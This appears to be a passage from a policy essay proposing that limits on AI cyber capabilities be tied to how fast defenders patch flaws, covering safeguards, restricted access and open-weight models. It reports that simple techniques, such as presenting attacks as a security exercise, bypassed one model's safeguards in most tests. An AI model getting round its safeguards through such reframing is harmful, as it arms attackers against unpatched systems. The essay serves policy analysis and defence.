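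For models available to the public, safeguards against misuse are the obvious first response. Developers could repeat the timed test with the safeguards on and let the testers try to bypass them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. Ament and colleagues met no refusals from GLM-5.3 when they described their attacks as a security exercise. Safeguards that fail such tests shouldn't count towards keeping a model below a limit.

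Safeguards also can't easily separate attackers from defenders, who analyse the same patches to find out whether they are at risk. Restricting the most capable models to approved users avoids some of this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register to use their models that are most capable of exploitation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai chose temporary restrictions instead and delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A developer of an open-weight model has to apply the threshold before release because, as AISI points out, nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards and users can remove the safeguards.

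Restricted access can also give defenders a head start, which was the purpose of Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview. Patching data could help decide how long it should last. Large vendors typically take about 109 days to release a fix for a reported flaw. Adding the time that organisations took to install fixes in Qualys's 2025 data gives a rough schedule for a flaw that defenders find and report on the first day:

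| Share of systems fixed | Days for vendor | Days for owners | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 109 | 18 | About 4 months |
| 79% | 109 | 91 | About 6½ months |
| 87% | 109 | 182 | About 9½ months |
| 91% | 109 | 364 | About 15½ months |

The schedule combines data on different flaws and counts the owners' time from CISA's listing, so it is only approximate. It also ignores the time needed to find the flaws. But it shows that most of the first four months would be spent waiting for vendors, so getting patches from them faster would help more than small improvements in installation. A head start long enough to patch the last few systems is unrealistic if attackers can get a similar model within months.

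A head start lets defenders remove existing flaws before attackers have the model, but vendors will keep releasing patches after that, and each one will give attackers a new flaw to exploit. To prepare for those future patches, defenders would need to use the head start to make patching permanently faster. Mozilla's weekly updates are a step in that direction, and Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them. The security publication Lawfare compares restricted access to an "adaptation buffer", a period for building resilience between the first demonstration of a dangerous ability and its spread.

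Access to the model may not be enough for defenders to make use of the head start. Aspen Digital argues that the main limits are now checking reported flaws, the capacity of the people who maintain software, and the ability to absorb patches. Anthropic and other developers could therefore pay for some of this work during the head start. They could also end the restriction once a measured target is met, such as half of the systems in a named group getting urgent patches within three days, or on a fixed date if it isn't met by then. Commey recommends estimating how quickly the chosen defenders can deploy protection and how many systems they cover. These estimates would show whether a planned date was realistic.

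### Objections

A patching threshold doesn't cover zero-days, which have no patch when attackers first use them, so developers would still need a separate threshold for these. But patched flaws are usually easier to exploit, since the patch shows roughly where the flaw is. A model that can find and exploit zero-days will therefore almost always be able to exploit patched flaws too, and a patching threshold would probably give an earlier warning. Once a vendor fixes a zero-day, the patching curve also shows how many systems later attackers could still reach.

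Bias in the data matters much less for the percentile rule than for added exposure, where the time attackers would take without AI can decide the outcome. The worst problems are in the dates of first attacks, which the percentile rule doesn't need because it compares laboratory times with patching times. Patching data have faults too, such as leaving out machines that nobody scans, but the 19-day wait for Firefox fixes would have to be wrong by a factor of almost 40 to change Mythos Preview's result.

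AI could still make attacks faster even though Mandiant's average time to exploit is already negative. The average is negative because of zero-days, but the threshold concerns flaws that attackers exploit after the patch or would otherwise never exploit. Even after a zero-day attack, a model can give an exploit to other people, such as the second PaperCut attacker.

Developers may find it unfair that slow patching by others would tighten the limits on their models. Murphy and Stone note that companies with poor security rarely pay for the harm their breaches do to customers, so they have too little reason to improve. Tying limits to these companies' behaviour would shift some of the burden to AI developers. One reply is that a fast exploit is more dangerous when fewer systems are patched, whoever is to blame. The effect could also be small. In Qualys's data, the time organisations took to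 close half of instances rose from about 13 days in 2024 to about 18 in 2025, which would make no difference to a model that needs 12 hours. To give developers more certainty, the rule could use a competently managed group of systems and update its patching curve only once a year, but the limit would then respond less to changes at the slowest organisations.

Many unpatched systems have other protections, such as filters, separate networks or settings that make exploits fail. Ignoring them would exaggerate the danger, so developers can test models with the default protections on and lower the estimated share of vulnerable systems to account for the rest. They shouldn't assume that protections will always work, though. In one Firefox attack, GLM 5.3's first exploit couldn't read the file, so the model added more stages until it could.

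The strongest models have mostly passed any sensible speed limit already. Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit within an hour. Attackers are fast too. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Dream describes an attacker who had a working exploit nine hours after disclosure. A three-day limit can no longer distinguish leading models, but they still differ in the share of patches they can exploit, the cost of doing so and the kinds of software they can attack. GLM 5.3 broke every Firefox version in Epoch's test but failed on Chrome, and Opus 4.8 built no Windows exploits. These measures may also stop distinguishing models as they improve, and developers would then need them mainly to check whether safeguards work.

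The most serious practical objection is that open-weight models soon catch up. AISI found that the leading open-weight models in mid-2026 performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, about four months after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. In Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

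A delay of 4 to 7 months is long enough to fix newly found flaws on roughly half to four fifths of systems, if the schedule above is right and defenders start immediately. AISI also describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, though it is uncertain whether the gap will keep shrinking. A longer delay would require open-weight model developers to accept limits too. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for all companies, which outsiders could audit and an oversight body might eventually enforce. Z.ai promised to publish a safety framework, but Jackson and colleagues found that it had not done so when they did their analysis, published in January 2026.
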